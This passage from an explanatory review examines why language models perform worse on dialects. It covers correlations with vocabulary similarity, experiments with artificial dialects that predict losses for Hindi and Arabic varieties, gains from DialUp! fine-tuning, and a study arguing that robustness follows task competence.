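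### Which dialects have larger gaps

To predict the score on an untested dialect, researchers need to know what makes dialects difficult. Kantharuban and colleagues compared the performance of translation and speech-recognition systems from 2023 or earlier with several properties of each dialect and its speakers. The table shows the correlations, with the signs for speech recognition reversed here so that a positive number always means systems did better on dialects with more of the property. An asterisk marks statistically significant results.

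| Property | Translation into the dialect | Translation from the dialect | Speech recognition, multilingual systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary similar to the best-performing variety | 0.48* | 0.69* | 0.70* |
| Similar vowels | – | – | 0.49* |
| Size of the economy | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Income per person | 0.16 | 0.31* | −0.44* |
| Population | 0.04 | −0.13 | 0.30 |
| Human Development Index | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.23 |

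Similar vocabulary was the only property with a clear positive correlation in all three columns. Even for vocabulary, a correlation of 0.69 accounts for less than half of the variation between dialects (0.69² ≈ 0.48). Higher income per person correlated with better translation but worse speech recognition.

The weak results for wealth and population may partly reflect which dialects were included. Some of the wealth and population figures exist only for whole countries, so the researchers had to leave out groups within a country, such as speakers of Kven Finnish in Norway. Wealth might matter more if the comparison included poorer minorities.

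More training data didn't have a consistent effect either. When Kantharuban and colleagues fine-tuned two translation systems on Vernacular Malay, one improved quickly and the other barely improved. Training on Low German improved translation from it into English, but translation into it remained poor. They concluded that the language alone isn't enough to predict how large a performance gap will be or how much data would close it, because both also depend on the task and the model.

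### Predicting a loss from linguistic distance

"Similar vocabulary" combines several kinds of difference. Bafna and colleagues separated them by making artificial relatives of seven languages, including Hindi, Arabic and German. They controlled four kinds of change:

- **Sounds and spelling.** A program picks a share of all combinations of a letter and its two neighbours, and replaces the letter with one for a similar sound. It makes the same change everywhere in the text. The Bangla words for "after" above (*por*, *for*, *hor*) are a natural example of such a change.
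- **Endings.** The program changes a share of the language's most common word endings.
- **Function words.** It changes the sounds in a share of words such as "the" and "of".
- **Content words.** It replaces a share of the other words with invented ones that follow the language's spelling patterns.

When the researchers selected half of the function words and 30% of the content words for change, "is supposed to provide all the necessities" became "es constaines du provide ayl the necessities". They then tested BLOOMZ, a multilingual model from before 2024 with 7 billion weights, on translation into English, inference and choosing the end of a story.

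On average, scores fell roughly linearly as the share of changes increased. Replacing content words lowered scores more than changing function words did. BLOOMZ handled new endings best, losing only 50 to 70% of its score above chance when all the common endings changed.

To place a real dialect among the artificial ones, researchers need a list of words in the standard with their dialect equivalents. For each ending in the list, they count how often the dialect has a different one, and then average over all endings:

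share of endings changed = the average, over all endings, of (times changed / times it occurs)

If three endings occur 10 times each and change in 9, 1 and 2 of those occurrences, the share is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.2) / 3, or 0.4. The calculation for sounds and words is similar. Bafna and colleagues calculated these shares for 19 real varieties and found that the varieties' losses generally followed the same trends as those of the artificial languages. Here are the relatives of Hindi and Arabic, with the share of words changed and the loss in translation into English.

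| Standard | Variety | Content words changed | Function words changed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Magahi | 0.14 | 0.70 | 26.5% |
| Hindi | Awadhi | 0.15 | 0.67 | 34.4% |
| Hindi | Chhattisgarhi | 0.18 | 0.67 | 41.1% |
| Hindi | Maithili | 0.20 | 0.81 | 49.7% |
| Hindi | Bhojpuri | 0.24 | 0.79 | 42.6% |
| Arabic | Najdi | 0.02 | 0.02 | 12.6% |
| Arabic | Yemeni | 0.06 | 0.25 | 15.5% |
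| Arabic | Iraqi | 0.09 | 0.32 | 56.3% |
| Arabic | Egyptian | 0.19 | 0.50 | 40.3% |
| Arabic | Tunisian | 0.20 | 0.43 | 21.3% |
| Arabic | Levantine | 0.21 | 0.55 | 30.9% |
| Arabic | North Levantine | 0.21 | 0.64 | 19.7% |
| Arabic | Moroccan | 0.32 | 0.60 | 9.3% |

Among the relatives of Hindi, those with a larger share of changed content words generally had larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.9. Among the Arabic dialects, the correlation is about −0.1. Moroccan has the most new content words but the smallest loss, whereas in DialectalArabicMMLU it had the largest loss of the five dialects. Iraqi is close to standard Arabic but lost more than half of its score. Each test had 300 sentences, so chance is unlikely to explain such a wide difference.

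Bafna and colleagues suspect that a model's training included text in a variety when the model loses much less performance on it than expected. For example, BLOOMZ translated Galician better than Spanish, a related language with more resources, and they think the Galician test sentences may have leaked into its training data. Real varieties also tended to lose less than artificial ones at the same distance from the standard. Even if a real word is missing from the standard, it may have appeared in a multilingual model's training data as part of another language, which isn't possible for an invented word.

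The method also leaves out some real differences. It doesn't model changes in grammar, and it counts a content word as changed only if the word doesn't exist in the standard language. If Swiss German used *Wecker* where the German training sentences had *Alarm*, the method would count no change, because *Wecker* is also a standard German word.

Distance alone also cannot fully predict losses, because two dialects at the same distance can have very different ones. The researchers made ten artificial languages from Hindi and another ten from Arabic, using identical settings within each set, so the languages in a set differed only in which sounds and words were changed. The standard deviation of the losses was about 4 percentage points in translation. It was 9 to 16 points in the other two tasks, because an answer in those tasks often depends on one or two words.

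This is still better evidence about distance than Trans-EnV provides, since Trans-EnV made more changes to the more distant dialects and never tested real ones. But the real varieties that Bafna and colleagues used to check their predictions all have test data. A word list is much easier to make than a test, so researchers could apply the method to many untested dialects, but we don't know if it would work as well for them.

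### Training on artificial dialects

*DialUp!* uses the same artificial languages for training. The researchers fine-tuned translation models on altered text in one large language per family, such as Italian or Hindi, and tested them on that language's real relatives, which were not in the fine-tuning data. The table shows results for M2M-100, a translation model from Meta, on the 38 varieties where it scored below 25 BLEU before fine-tuning.

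| Family | Varieties | BLEU before | Gain from random changes | Gain from artificial dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 6 | 9.6 | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Indic | 4 | 12.6 | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| French-related creoles | 8 | 5.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Turkic | 4 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Austronesian | 9 | 10.8 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Arabic | 7 | 20.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Training on random changes to letters and words barely helped, so the model needed training on changes like those in real languages. Before that training, it left the Ligurian phrase *da redue a mortalitæ do Ebola* untranslated. Afterwards, it translated the phrase as "to reduce Ebola mortality". The researchers caution that many of the improved translations may still be unusable.

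The large differences between families are direct evidence against the first premise. If the researchers had tested only Romance languages, their method would seem to double a model's score, but if they had tested only Arabic dialects, it would seem hardly worth using. They suggest that the method helps less with Arabic because Arabic spelling often hides differences in pronunciation, which makes the artificial dialects less like the real ones. The test may also be part of the reason, since the Arabic dialect sentences in FLORES-200 are so close to Standard Arabic.

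The researchers also looked for properties that could predict which varieties would benefit, and found only one significant predictor, the score before training. Weaker varieties gained more (correlations of −0.45 for M2M-100 and −0.52 for Aya-23, a general language model). Similarity to the large language did not correlate significantly with the gain. Varieties at a medium distance may have benefited most, but the researchers couldn't separate this from differences between families. To predict the benefit for a new dialect, one would first have to test the model on it.

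Another of their methods replaces a dialect's function words with those of the large language before translation. It raised M2M-100's scores by an average of 12.0 points in the Indic group and 8.0 in the Romance group, but made almost no difference in the Austronesian group. It requires a word list for each dialect, so it can't help with undocumented dialects.

### Does robustness come with competence?

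*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) argues that models become robust simply by getting better at a task, and that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately. If this is right, the choice of dialects to test matters much less.

Nine open models answered 100 questions from each of six tests. Each question came in 24 versions, which combined two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, three noise settings and two levels of output randomness. A model counted as robust on a question if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Across all models and tests, performance accounted for 92.4% of the variation in robustness.

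Accuracy and consistency are partly linked by definition, because a model that answers correctly every time is also consistent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues therefore compared the results with what would happen if errors were random. In that case, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 24 versions right for 0.97²⁴, or about 48%, of the questions. On a test of film reviews, however, models that all scored 95 to 97% were consistent on 81 to 94% of the questions.

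But this is a low bar, since errors are not random. A hard question tends to be hard in every version, and a model that always failed the same three questions out of 100 in the same way would be perfectly consistent. Competence also didn't explain some differences in consistency. Two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, scored within a point of each other on a test of yes-or-no questions, but one was consistent on 78% of them and the other on 56%.

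None of the 24 versions was in a dialect. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues state that they tested only light changes to the prompt that preserved its meaning, and that their conclusions may not extend to other kinds of robustness. Dialects can contain words and constructions that a model doesn't know, which is a different problem from extra spaces or a paraphrase in standard English. In the models Yang tested, African American English lowered scores more on average than random damage to the text.

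Other results suggest that competence in the standard is not enough to handle its dialects. GBERT and mBERT tagged Standard German equally well, but mBERT was much better on Alsatian. Although these models are older, the larger version of Jais-2, a recent Arabic model, was much better at standard Arabic than the smaller one but still had almost the same dialect gap. Kantharuban and colleagues found that translation systems better at the standard tended to have larger gaps, though weaker systems' scores also have less room to fall.

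Some evidence supports the argument. GPT-4o did almost as well on the Vietnamese school questions in dialect as in the standard, and OpenAI's o1 did only slightly worse on reasoning problems when they were written in African American English. Strong models may well have only small gaps between dialect and standard when the task is easy for them and they know most of the dialect's words. This is much less certain for dialects with little written text, which are also the least likely to have a test.
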